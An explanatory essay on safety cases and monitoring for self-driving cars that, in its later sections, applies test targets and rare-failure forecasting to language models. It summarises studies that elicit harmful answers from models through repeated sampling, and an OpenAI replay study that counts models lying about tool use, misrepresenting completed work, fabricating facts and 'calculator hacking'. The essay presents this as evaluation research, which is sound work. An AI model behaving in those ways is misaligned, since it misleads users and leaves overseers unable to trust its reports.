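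Waymo's vehicles were illegally passing stopped school buses while the company was reporting far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Both can be true because passing a stopped bus usually hurts nobody. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 100 buses and each pass has a one in 10,000 chance of injuring a child. The expected number of injuries is 0.01, so the crash record will almost certainly not reveal the problem.

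The choice of exposure measure can also hide the problem. If those 100 passes occur in 200 million miles, the rate is one per 2 million miles, which sounds low. If the cars met only 2,000 stopped buses over that distance, they failed to stop for one in 20. The second rate is the relevant one for children getting off a bus, and for ISO's rule against unreasonable risk to specific road users.

More training does not always solve such a problem. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single trained system does most of the driving and engineers cannot easily tell which data will correct a fault. The heavy-tail calculation assumes that every fix works, so it may be too optimistic. A developer needs about 3,000 new encounters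 with stopped buses, all without a failure, to claim with 95% confidence that its updated cars fail to stop for at most one bus in 1,000.

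## Building and monitoring the safety argument that UL 4600 asks for

When the taxi company is ready to release its cars, it has results from road tests, simulations and staged encounters, and analyses of known dangers. None of these shows by itself that the cars are safe enough, so the company has to explain in its safety case why they do so together. UL 4600 gives the criteria for judging that explanation.

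### An argument about pedestrians

In a safety case, arguments connect claims to evidence. Koopman (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*, gives the example of a claim that a car avoids pedestrians. The supporting argument is that the car detects pedestrians and steers around them, or stops if it cannot. Each part of that argument needs its own evidence.

The taxi company might claim that its cars fail to yield to a pedestrian in at most one encounter in 10,000. To yield, a car must detect the person, decide to give way and stop in time. The company allows each step to fail in at most one encounter in 30,000, a third of the overall limit. For each step, the table shows invented evidence and a defeater, which is a fact that would make the claim false or the evidence inadequate.

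| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the person in time | 123,000 recorded encounters, replayed through the software without a late detection | The recordings include hardly anyone in a wheelchair |
| The car decides to give way | 123,000 simulated crossings without a wrong decision | The software relies on shirt colour to predict who will step out, and the simulations never varied it |
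| The car stops in time | 123,000 logged stops, all within the expected distance | Nearly all the stops were gentle, and worn tyres matter most in hard braking |

The shirt example comes from *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019). Testers tend to vary the things that matter to people, such as a child's size or the weather, but a trained system may have learned an accidental pattern that no tester would think of. A car can also pass a test by luck. If its route planner has a random element, it may avoid a pedestrian it never detected, and a tester who checks only for collisions will record a success.

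The measured rates are one part of the evidence. With 123,000 trials and no failures, each step meets its limit at about 98.3% confidence, so all three limits hold at once with at least 95% confidence. The failure rates add up because a failure at any step stops the car from yielding. But the detection result supports its claim only if the recordings resemble the streets where the taxis will drive, reviewers noticed every late detection, and the company releases the same version of the software that it tested. The safety case has to argue for each of these conditions separately.

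Testing the whole car would support the same overall claim with only 30,000 clean encounters. If 100 taxis each meet 20 pedestrians a day, that takes 15 days. Splitting the claim requires more trials, but the company can run many of them without putting a pedestrian at risk, and the results show which step is weak.

One failure in 10,000 is also a poor standard, since this fleet would fail to yield about once every five days. Showing a limit of one in 10 million directly would take the fleet 41 years, because it would need 30 million encounters without a failure. The company would then have to rely more on other arguments, such as having two kinds of sensor that rarely miss the same person. Setting out those arguments in a safety case makes them explicit but does not make up for the missing encounters.

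*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) distinguishes valid arguments from sound ones. An argument is valid if true premises would give enough confidence in its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The pedestrian argument could be valid but unsound if a few worn tyres made one of its premises false.

Koopman, Kane and Black list other mistakes they have seen in safety arguments for automated vehicles. Some developers dismiss a danger as unrealistic without data to support that judgment. In some test cars, the emergency button sends its signal through the main driving computer, so the fault that makes someone press the button can also stop the button from working.

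A safety driver can create a false sense of security too. Koopman and Osyk (2019) point out that the risk in a supervised road test depends on how often the system fails and how often the driver fails to correct it. If the system fails every 100 miles and an alert driver misses one failure in 1,000, there is one uncorrected failure per 100,000 miles. If the developer improves the system to one failure per 10,000 miles, but the driver becomes bored and misses one in five, the rate doubles to one uncorrected failure per 50,000 miles.

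### How UL 4600 is organised

Chapters 5 to 17 of UL 4600 set out what a safety case should contain. Koopman's *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022) goes through them in order. The questions in the table apply each chapter to the pedestrian claim.

| Chapter | Subject | Question for the taxi company |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The safety case | Does the evidence support every step of the argument? |
| 6 | Hazards and risks | How badly could a car hurt someone if it failed to yield? |
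| 7 | People and other road users | Can pedestrians tell whether the car will stop? |
| 8 | Autonomy functions | Can the detector find people of every size and posture? |
| 9 | Software and system engineering | Who reviews changes to the braking software? |
| 10 | Dependability | What happens if a camera fails near a crossing? |
| 11 | Data and networking | How does the car handle an outdated map? |
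| 12 | Verification, validation and testing | Do the tests resemble normal service? |
| 13 | Tools, bought-in parts and older components | How accurate is the simulator? |
| 14 | Lifecycle | What could a software update make worse? |
| 15 | Maintenance | Who checks the tyres and cleans the sensors? |
| 16 | Safety performance indicators | How often do the cars detect people too late? |
| 17 | Assessment | Who has checked the argument independently? |

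The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) does not require the work to follow the order of its chapters. It requires a few specific documents, such as a hazard log, but accepts any reasonable method of finding the hazards.

Each chapter sets out its requirements in numbered clauses. Each clause has a list of "prompt elements", the more detailed points that the safety case should address. Each element is graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The lists also include pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid.

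*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of the grades. UL 4600 requires developers to use safety performance indicators for aspects of the vehicle's behaviour that tests cannot easily reproduce. These indicators are measurements that can show that a claim in the safety case is false. The standard highly recommends but does not require measuring the company's safety culture. Koopman and Widen note that the same grade applies to adding up the risk from all hazards, so someone judging a rate claim should check for that total even if the developer conforms to the standard.

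Developers can leave out topics that do not apply to their vehicle. For example, a delivery robot without seats does not need a plan for getting passengers out after a crash. "You only have to do the stuff that matters," Koopman told Mobility Engineering. UL describes the lists as non-exhaustive, so developers also have to add topics that the lists lack, including any specific to the streets where their vehicles operate.

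### Independent assessment and what conformance means

A developer first assesses its own safety case, and then an independent assessor examines it. The assessor can work for the same company, although Koopman encourages developers to use an outside firm.

The independent assessor's job grew with the second edition in March 2022. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in September 2021, describes the job as mainly an audit of whether the safety case is complete and traceable, with technical judgement left to the developer's own experts. The assessor must now also examine the technical substance. For the pedestrian claim, this means checking whether the recordings are good evidence, as well as whether the safety case cites them.

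The resulting report describes how far the developer has met the standard but does not reveal what is in the safety case. The developer gets no special certificate and does not have to publish anything. According to Koopman, only the people in the room know about the assessor's final approval.

Conformance shows that an assessor found the safety case acceptable under UL's criteria. The developer proposes the acceptable level of risk, so two taxi companies could both conform even if one accepted ten times as many injuries per mile as the other, as long as each justified its limit to its assessor. UL (2020) also sets no requirements for the ethics of releasing a product. Even after an assessor approves the safety case, regulators and society still have to decide whether the public should bear the remaining risk.

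### Safety performance indicators

A safety case that is convincing at release can be wrong a month later if, for example, the city opens a new tram line or an update changes how the cars detect cyclists. UL 4600 therefore requires developers to keep checking the safety case against measurements, which Chapter 16 calls safety performance indicators (SPIs).

UL originally defined safety performance indicators (SPIs) loosely, as performance measurements related to safety. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, found that people were applying the term to measurements with little connection to safety, such as how smoothly a car takes corners. They proposed that an SPI must use "a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". Ratiu and colleagues quote this wording as the definition in the standard's 2023 edition.

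Under this definition, an SPI needs a measured value, a threshold and a claim that depends on the comparison. The share of pedestrians that a camera misses becomes an SPI when the safety case includes a claim that holds only if that share is at most, say, 2%. If the measured share then rises to 3%, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the safety case or the car. Without such a claim, a measured miss rate of 1% is not an SPI, because the misses may be harmless if other sensors detect those pedestrians.

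Lagging indicators count harm and other events that have already happened to the whole vehicle, such as crashes. Leading indicators, such as sensor faults, missed detections and unexpected activations of a backup system, are meant to give warning before anyone is hurt. The distinction is not always sharp. Wagner and Carlan class near misses as lagging, although a near miss can also warn of a crash. UL does not let developers rely on lagging indicators alone. It also highly recommends that they compare the harm predicted from leading indicators with the harm that occurs, so they can correct the predictions.

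An indicator needs enough exposure to be informative. If the taxi company allows one crash of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single crash after 10 million does not prove that the limit is wrong, because it may be the one the company allowed for. Koopman and Kane explain that the company must look at the whole fleet's record to distinguish bad luck from a trend. A record without such a crash can be just as uninformative, because after 10 million kilometres the zero-failure bound is still about 30 times the limit.

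Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off. A fleet exactly at the limit would have two such crashes on average over 200 million kilometres. The table compares two possible thresholds.

| Number of crashes that triggers action | Chance of a false alarm if the fleet is at the limit | Chance of missing a crash rate three times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 6% |
| 6 | 2% | 45% |

A company that wants few false alarms will often fail to notice that its fleet is three times as dangerous as claimed. Leading indicators help because they count more frequent events, but only if those events are related to crashes.

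### What happens after a violation

The taxi company can use its limit on late detections, one in 30,000 encounters, as a leading indicator. Its 100 cars meet 14,000 pedestrians a week, so it expects no more than about one late detection every two weeks. One week, engineers reviewing the recordings find five. Nobody was hurt, because the cars had just enough room to brake hard. But if the cars were exactly at the limit, the chance of five or more late detections in a week would be about one in 8,000.

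The engineers find that all five happened at dusk after a software update. Until they fix the problem, the company can lower the cars' speed near crossings, stop running them at dusk or, in an extreme case, take the whole fleet off the road. Ratiu and colleagues advise basing the deadline for a response on fleet size and the increase in risk. A fault that is tolerable for a day in 100 cars could cause many more dangerous encounters in 10,000.

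The company also has to correct the safety case. The 123,000 recordings had evidently included too few encounters at dusk, so the claim about detection was weaker than it looked. Fixing only the software would leave the same gap in the tests for the next version. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, describe using this kind of feedback to improve the vehicle's design, the safety case and the estimate of the risk.

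UL makes the indicators part of software version control. Developers have to record which version produced each measurement and consider whether an update requires new indicators. Without those records, the engineers might have averaged the five late detections with months of good results from the old software and not noticed a problem.

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 also requires monitoring after release. Before release, the developer sets up a process for finding hazards that the earlier analysis missed and for noticing changes in the surroundings, such as new traffic rules. The developer then evaluates the risk and decides whether to act. In the dusk example, an engineer following ISO 21448 would look for the triggering condition and the weakness it activates, then return to the earlier steps of the procedure. UL 4600 adds a threshold fixed in advance and a link from the new evidence to the claim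 it contradicts. A developer can use ISO 21448's analysis to find the cause of an SPI violation, and Wagner and Carlan suggest using leading indicators to identify triggering conditions.

### How a set of indicators can mislead

A violated SPI shows that its claim is false, but the claim may also be false when the SPI is satisfied. Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom worked for Volkswagen or its software company CARIAD, examined this weakness by treating the use of SPIs as a separate safety argument. Its top claim is that the SPIs keep the safety case valid throughout the vehicle's life. This depends on three further claims: that the developer has chosen suitable SPIs, collects and analyses violations in time, and responds effectively.

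They then listed 11 ways these claims could fail. For example, a large safety case may contain too many claims to monitor, so the dangerous one may have no indicator. A leading indicator may not predict harm. Engineers may not find the cause of a violation, or may find it only after someone has been injured.

Ratiu and colleagues proposed eight "meta-SPIs" to detect such failures by monitoring how well the indicators work. The table gives simplified descriptions of six of them.

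| Problem | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The indicators do not cover the cause of a loss | A crash occurs without any earlier violation lower in the safety case |
| Detailed indicators do not predict wider failures | A high-level claim fails while every indicator beneath it looks normal |
| Analysis is too slow | New violations arrive before engineers have analysed earlier ones of the same kind |
| Engineers cannot diagnose the problem | An investigation ends without a clear cause |
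| The correction does not work | The same violation happens again afterwards |
| The restrictions are too weak | Violations continue after the company limits the service |

Engineers are more likely to fall behind in analysing violations as a fleet grows. If 100 taxis produce one violation every 20 days and engineers need ten days to analyse it, they can keep up. With 1,000 taxis, a violation occurs every two days, and the backlog grows unless the company hires more engineers or speeds up the analysis.

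Some warnings come too late to prevent the first injury, because a crash can be the first sign that the indicators missed its cause. Ratiu and colleagues describe their set of indicators as incomplete and had not yet tested it on a real fleet, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that monitoring works. Coverage also depends on what the indicators count, as the school-bus violations showed.

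### Positive trust balance

Monitoring can begin only once cars are on the road, so the company still needs a basis for releasing them. The proposal to release a car on a reasonable expectation of safety, then learn from the road, is what Koopman and Wagner call "positive trust balance". They base it on four questions:

- Is the vehicle as safe as the developer can feasibly measure?
- Has the developer applied enough engineering rigour?
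- Does it have a reliable way to learn from experience on the road?
- Does it have a transparent safety culture?

The developer has to address all four. To show engineering rigour, it could follow standards such as ISO 21448 and UL 4600. On feedback and culture, it has to show that it will collect field data throughout each vehicle's life, make changes in response, and be open about whether those changes improve safety.

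Koopman and Wagner compare this with aviation, where manufacturers rely on testing, good engineering and safety culture rather than flying a new aircraft for billions of hours to measure its crash rate before it carries passengers. Koopman and Wagner recognise that the comparison has limits, because nobody knows how to prove that a system based on machine learning will be safe. They therefore give field feedback a larger role and accept that a developer will know at release only that its car is "apparently safe".

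Positive trust balance does not provide a rate, because it has no formula for combining a good safety culture with ten million incident-free miles. Two reasonable assessors could weigh them differently. A developer who wants to claim a maximum rate must still derive it from data and stated assumptions, for example with the conservative Bayesian method.

Trust also depends on what the company promises to do in the future. If the taxi company justifies releasing its cars partly by promising to monitor late detections, and later cuts the team that reviews the recordings, it loses that part of the justification even though the cars haven't changed. The safety case therefore has to cover the company as well as its vehicles.

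### The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework

Wagner and Carlan of Edge Case Research turned positive trust balance into a general template for safety cases. The template's top claim is that the automated driver is safe enough for its operational design domain, and three further claims support it.

"Live It Right" is the claim that the organisation can be trusted, and covers safety culture, management and the choice of acceptable risk. "Engineer It Right" covers the design and testing of the system. "Operate It Right" is the claim that the organisation has the necessary restrictions in place, such as keeping cars away from school zones, and that dangerous conditions occur about as often as the engineers expected.

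Rates enter the safety argument through fault trees, diagrams that show how combinations of conditions can cause a hazard. Engineers give each condition an expected or maximum frequency and calculate the risk from the whole tree. They then compare these figures with results from simulations, road tests and normal service, so they can find a wrong assumption without waiting for an injury. If the tree assumes that pedestrians step out from behind parked vans once per 1,000 miles, but the taxis encounter this once per 200 miles, the actual risk from that path through the tree is five times the estimate, other things being equal.

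Wagner and Carlan want the safety case to be "live", with links to current test results and automatic checks of which claims a change might affect. This would reduce the risk of relying on an outdated safety case. They acknowledge that setting up the indicators and checks takes a lot of time, and that when an indicator fails, companies still need a way to weigh safety against keeping the service running.

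Edge Case Research published the top nine levels of the argument but kept the templates for the supporting documents private. An outsider can therefore see what a developer should claim, but not all of what the company would accept as evidence. The framework did not yet cover cybersecurity.

### What the vehicle companies have published

Uber ATG, Uber's self-driving unit, published its safety case framework on 16 July 2019, before UL 4600 came out. Its head of safety, Nat Beuse, told Mobility Engineering that the company was not claiming to "know everything", and that anyone using UL 4600 would still have work to do. According to Wagner and Carlan, Uber ATG was the first organisation to use a safety case for self-driving cars, and a team from Edge Case Research reviewed the framework independently before publication. Edge Case Research knew the subject well, but it sells tools and services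 for making safety cases, so it stood to gain if more companies used them.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, bought Uber ATG and adopted the framework. In 2023, it published the top four levels of its own argument. Aurora makes five main claims about its vehicles and organisation:

- The vehicle drives proficiently in normal operation.
- It responds safely when something fails.
- It can cope with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
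- The company continuously evaluates and improves the vehicle and its safety processes.
- The company is trustworthy.

Waymo also described its approach in 2023. Its top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, the same concept that ISO uses. Waymo divides hazards into those from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation. It evaluates the arguments and the evidence with a procedure called a Case Credibility Assessment. By contrast, Edge Case Research relies on templates and checklists.

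Wagner and Carlan find that the Aurora and Waymo frameworks broadly match their own. This suggests some agreement about what a safety case should cover, though they were comparing competing frameworks with one they had designed. Even where frameworks cover the same topics, the evidence can differ. Two companies can both claim that their vehicles drive proficiently but support the claim with very different tests.

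The published frameworks explain the structure of the arguments, but much of the supporting detail stays inside the companies. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) notes that manufacturers often describe their approach to safety in prose reports. These are easier for the public to read than a large diagram of claims, but they can make it harder to see which result supports which claim. To check the taxi company's claim about pedestrians, an outsider would need the number of encounters, the definition of a late detection, the software version and a list of any failures the company excluded. Without those details, an outsider can use the framework to judge whether the company asked sensible questions, but not whether its answers are correct.

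Companies have reasons to keep a full safety case secret, since it may reveal how their sensors work or which weaknesses an attacker could exploit. They could still give the evidence to a regulator or an outside assessor in confidence, and publish the claims, thresholds and results. Wagner and Carlan warn that regulators often receive "incomplete and optimistic views of risk", and a summary written by the developer could easily reinforce those views.

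### Objections to safety cases

Safety cases are much older than self-driving cars. British rules on major chemical hazards called for them in the 1980s, and their use later spread to other industries, so their critics have decades of experience to draw on.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She recommended that they instead look for ways the system could be unsafe. In the pedestrian example, an engineer who needs 123,000 clean encounters may be tempted to reclassify a late detection as a labelling error.

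A safety case can fail badly, as the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 shows. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger, but the people responsible had treated it largely as paperwork. They assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for decades. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, easier to understand and more focused on the real risks, and suggested calling them "risk cases".

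UL 4600 addresses some of these problems. Its long lists of hazards and pitfalls make developers consider things they might prefer to ignore, and an independent assessor can challenge their reasoning. Engineers must state what would prove them wrong when they write defeaters, and SPIs can show that a claim is false even after everyone has approved it. Wagner and Carlan also invite outsiders to submit defeaters for their published argument.

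These measures work only if people use them critically. An assessor employed by the developer may hesitate to delay a release, and engineers can choose defeaters they already know how to answer. Following a standard with hundreds of pages of prompts could also become a paperwork exercise. The process has probably done more than produce documents if the safety case has changed a decision, for example if the taxi company closed a route or delayed a release because a claim failed.

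There is also little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson observed that most of the literature offered opinions or explained how to write safety cases, without testing whether they worked. Comparisons over time are difficult because safety cases are often introduced with other reforms. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. It also changed how it regulated the industry, so a later fall in accidents could not be credited to safety cases alone.

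Comparing accident rates at companies with and without safety cases would run into the same shortage of events as a vehicle test. If ten companies had safety cases and ten did not, and each company without one had a serious accident every 20 years on average, the group without them would expect five accidents in ten years. Even if safety cases halved the rate, the other group would expect 2.5, and the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers could learn more by giving assessors safety cases with deliberate flaws and counting how many of the flaws they find. That would test whether assessors catch bad arguments, but not whether catching them prevents injuries.

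## Applying scenario sorting and test targets to language models

A language model can work as designed and still tell a patient that a medicine is on its way when nobody has ordered it. ISO's SOTIF standard addresses the same kind of danger in vehicles. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, compare traditional safety engineering with the safety frameworks that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others use for their most advanced models. They see a focus on SOTIF in those frameworks too, but find that developers pay more attention to what a model can do than to where people will use it. To apply ISO's method, a developer needs to know where people will use the model, because the same mistake can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

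### A counterpart for each element

Suppose patients use an assistant to order repeat prescriptions, and it sometimes confirms an order without checking the pharmacy system's reply. If that system times out, the assistant may confirm an order that the pharmacy never received. The table matches ISO's terms to parts of this example. Some of the matches have a published precedent in another kind of system, and the rest are proposals.

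| ISO 21448 element | Counterpart for a language model | Prescription example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | A weakness in the model, its instructions or its tools | Reports success without checking | Published for vehicles |
| Triggering condition | A kind of request, context or tool state | The pharmacy system times out | Published for a navigation system; proposal for language models |
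| Hazardous behaviour | A harmful output or action | Confirms an order that does not exist | Published for vehicles |
| Operational design domain | The users, tasks, languages and tools that the claim covers | Repeat orders by adults, in English | Proposal |
| Four areas | Kinds of request, sorted by whether testers know them and how often they lead to harmful behaviour | See below | Area 3 published for a navigation system; otherwise proposal |
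| Acceptance criterion | A maximum rate of harm per session or user | One serious injury per billion sessions | Proposal |
| Validation target | A test result that supports the criterion | About 370 staged timeouts without a false confirmation, with other evidence | Proposal |
| Factorised harm rate | The frequency of the trigger multiplied by the probability of each later step | See below | Proposal |

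ISO already covers the functional insufficiencies of AI algorithms, but only in road vehicles. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to language models that control a car. It treats a very slow reply, a refusal to stop and a wrong manoeuvre as failures that can create hazards.

Hodge and colleagues provide the precedent for triggering conditions by turning conditions such as a narrow passage into simulator layouts. If the simulated system breaks a safety limit at any point during the run, the layout counts as a triggering condition and their software flags it as an area 3 discovery. They test a navigation system, so treating a typed request or a failed tool call as a triggering condition extends the idea beyond their work.

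In the prescription example, orders that the pharmacy accepts at once belong in area 1. Timeouts belong in area 2 once testers have seen them produce false confirmations. Area 3 might contain a reply that nobody on the team has considered, such as "accepted, awaiting stock", which the assistant would wrongly report as dispatched. A reply that nobody has considered but that the assistant would report correctly belongs in area 4.

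The harm rate splits into factors in the same way as for needless braking:

P(harm) = P(timeout) × P(false confirmation | timeout) × P(patient runs out | both) × P(serious injury | all three)

Suppose that the system times out in one session in 1,000 and that each of the other three probabilities is one in 100. The rate of serious injury is then one per billion sessions. Showing this directly would take 3 billion sessions without an injury. About 370 staged timeouts without a false confirmation would support the second probability, one in 100, with 97.5% confidence. Staging a timeout in software is far easier than putting an object in front of a car.

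Each of the other factors needs its own evidence and its own share of the permitted error. The pharmacy can use its logs to measure how often orders time out, but it needs medical data to learn what happens to patients who run out. The factors may also depend on each other. If timeouts are most common just before public holidays, patients will have less chance to discover the mistake before the pharmacy closes.

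### A billion users

OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. At that scale, an event that happens once per million user-weeks happens 1,200 times a week. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model would produce one harmful answer a day on average, although the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.

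After release, exposure is therefore much more plentiful than it is for cars. Supporting a limit of one event per million user-weeks takes 3 million user-weeks without an event, which a service of this size accumulates in about 25 minutes. The difficulty is noticing the events, since nobody can read all the conversations. Before release, the developer must judge the risk from a far smaller sample.

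The unit must also be chosen carefully. If each person sends 50 messages a week, one event per million user-weeks equals one per 50 million messages. The second figure looks much more reassuring, but both rates represent the same 1,200 events.

### When the same request gets different answers

Sorting scenarios into safe and unsafe is harder with a language model because its output is usually partly random. The same request can produce 999 safe answers and then a harmful one.

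Angell and colleagues measured the effect with 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without using any tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These are small models with openly available weights, so the percentages may not apply to commercial assistants, but a tester who asks only once can miss a rare failure and conclude that the model is safe.

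A request should therefore go into area 1 only if the probability of a harmful answer to it is below a stated limit. Ten thousand answers without a failure support a limit of three in 10,000. Even then, the result may apply only to that wording, because Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rephrasing could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

They also found a way to estimate these probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This is the same importance sampling that corrects a road test with too many rainy nights. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models because it requires access to the model's internals.

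### Forecasting the worst request

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures in large deployments from small tests. They used extreme value analysis, which car researchers apply to near misses. They measured how close a request comes to causing a failure by its elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 is a kind of near miss.

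The method takes the ten requests with the highest elicitation probabilities in a test set and fits a line to them:

ψ = −log(−log p)

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here p is the elicitation probability that about one request in n reaches or exceeds, and a and b come from the fit. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, it will reach 3.9 at 100,000 requests. The worst of those should produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

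In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them and used it to predict the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical model. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a deployment of up to 500,000 requests would show the behaviour. Forecasts made from 1,000 test requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

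Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. Their predictions for the worst request were off by an average factor of only 1.5.

Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of requests, but they tested it over at most three powers of ten. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion spans six, and in the near-miss example for cars, a slight bend in the pattern changed the answer a lot. They also took the test and deployment requests from the same source, so they did not measure what happens when users start asking for different things. Their forecasts can help a developer decide which behaviours to investigate, but with errors this large, they are weak evidence for a maximum rate.

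### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tried a more direct method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). It took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI ran the same checks on about 700,000 real conversations with the new model, GPT-5.4. The table compares the results for six of the behaviours, per 100,000 replies.

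| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2, the earlier model | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 281.2 | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

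In "calculator hacking", a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. This was 21 times as common as forecast. Most of the other forecasts were much closer, and multiplying each forecast by four would have covered 19 of the 20 observed rates. A developer could add a similar margin to future claims, but calculator hacking shows that even a generous margin can fail. The usual confidence calculation would not have revealed this risk, because it covers chance variation in the sample and not differences between the simulation and the real service.

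Those differences caused most of the largest errors. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, some rates still differed from those in normal use. They estimate that with an accurate environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Overall, the forecasts did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Scored on how well they fit the observed counts, they were better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. They beat the assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay is therefore most useful when a new model differs substantially from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

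Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses before releasing GPT-5.4 and revised their forecasts after the release but before seeing the results. They later found that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made replay look better. Replay had a small, statistically insignificant lead over the simple assumption before the corrections and was slightly behind it afterwards.

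They also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that were not on their list, much like ISO's search for unknown unsafe scenarios. Their threshold was 2.86 cases per 100,000 replies. A behaviour that common would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new types this common, the chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's conversations.

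This result depends on the audit catching every type that appears at least ten times. The main evidence that it does is one earlier case, calculator hacking, which the method would have found before the release of GPT-5.1. The threshold is also high for such a large service. If each of 1.2 billion weekly users received one reply, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur about 34,000 times a week.

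The rates also changed over time. For a typical behaviour, they varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. A claim based on two weeks in March may therefore not hold in September.

Outsiders can use public chat data as a substitute for OpenAI's private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, with five OpenAI models. In 95% of cases, the estimated rate of a behaviour was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours involving tool use or longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

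Tool replies are especially hard to replay because they depend on the state of the outside world. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate those replies for coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a matching copy of the code, a database of earlier tool replies and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to pick out the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without this extra information, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. But a realistic-looking simulation can still miss a rare trigger. If the simulated pharmacy system never times out, the prescription assistant will never give a false confirmation during the test.

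### Test rates and deployment rates

OpenAI also tests its models on "Challenging Prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in response to 5.7% of the relevant prompts. In normal use, Williams and colleagues found such content in 39 replies per 100,000, a rate about 150 times lower. Test rates can also be lower than rates in normal use. The model never helped with non-violent wrongdoing in the test, but did so in 11.4 replies per 100,000 in normal use.

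Test rates can mislead even about whether a behavior is becoming more or less common in normal use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the test rate for helping with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in normal use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

As with staged encounters on a test track, the developer must multiply a scenario's failure rate by how often the scenario arises. If a model misbehaves in 20% of runs of a scenario that arises in one session in 100,000, the scenario contributes one failure per 500,000 sessions.

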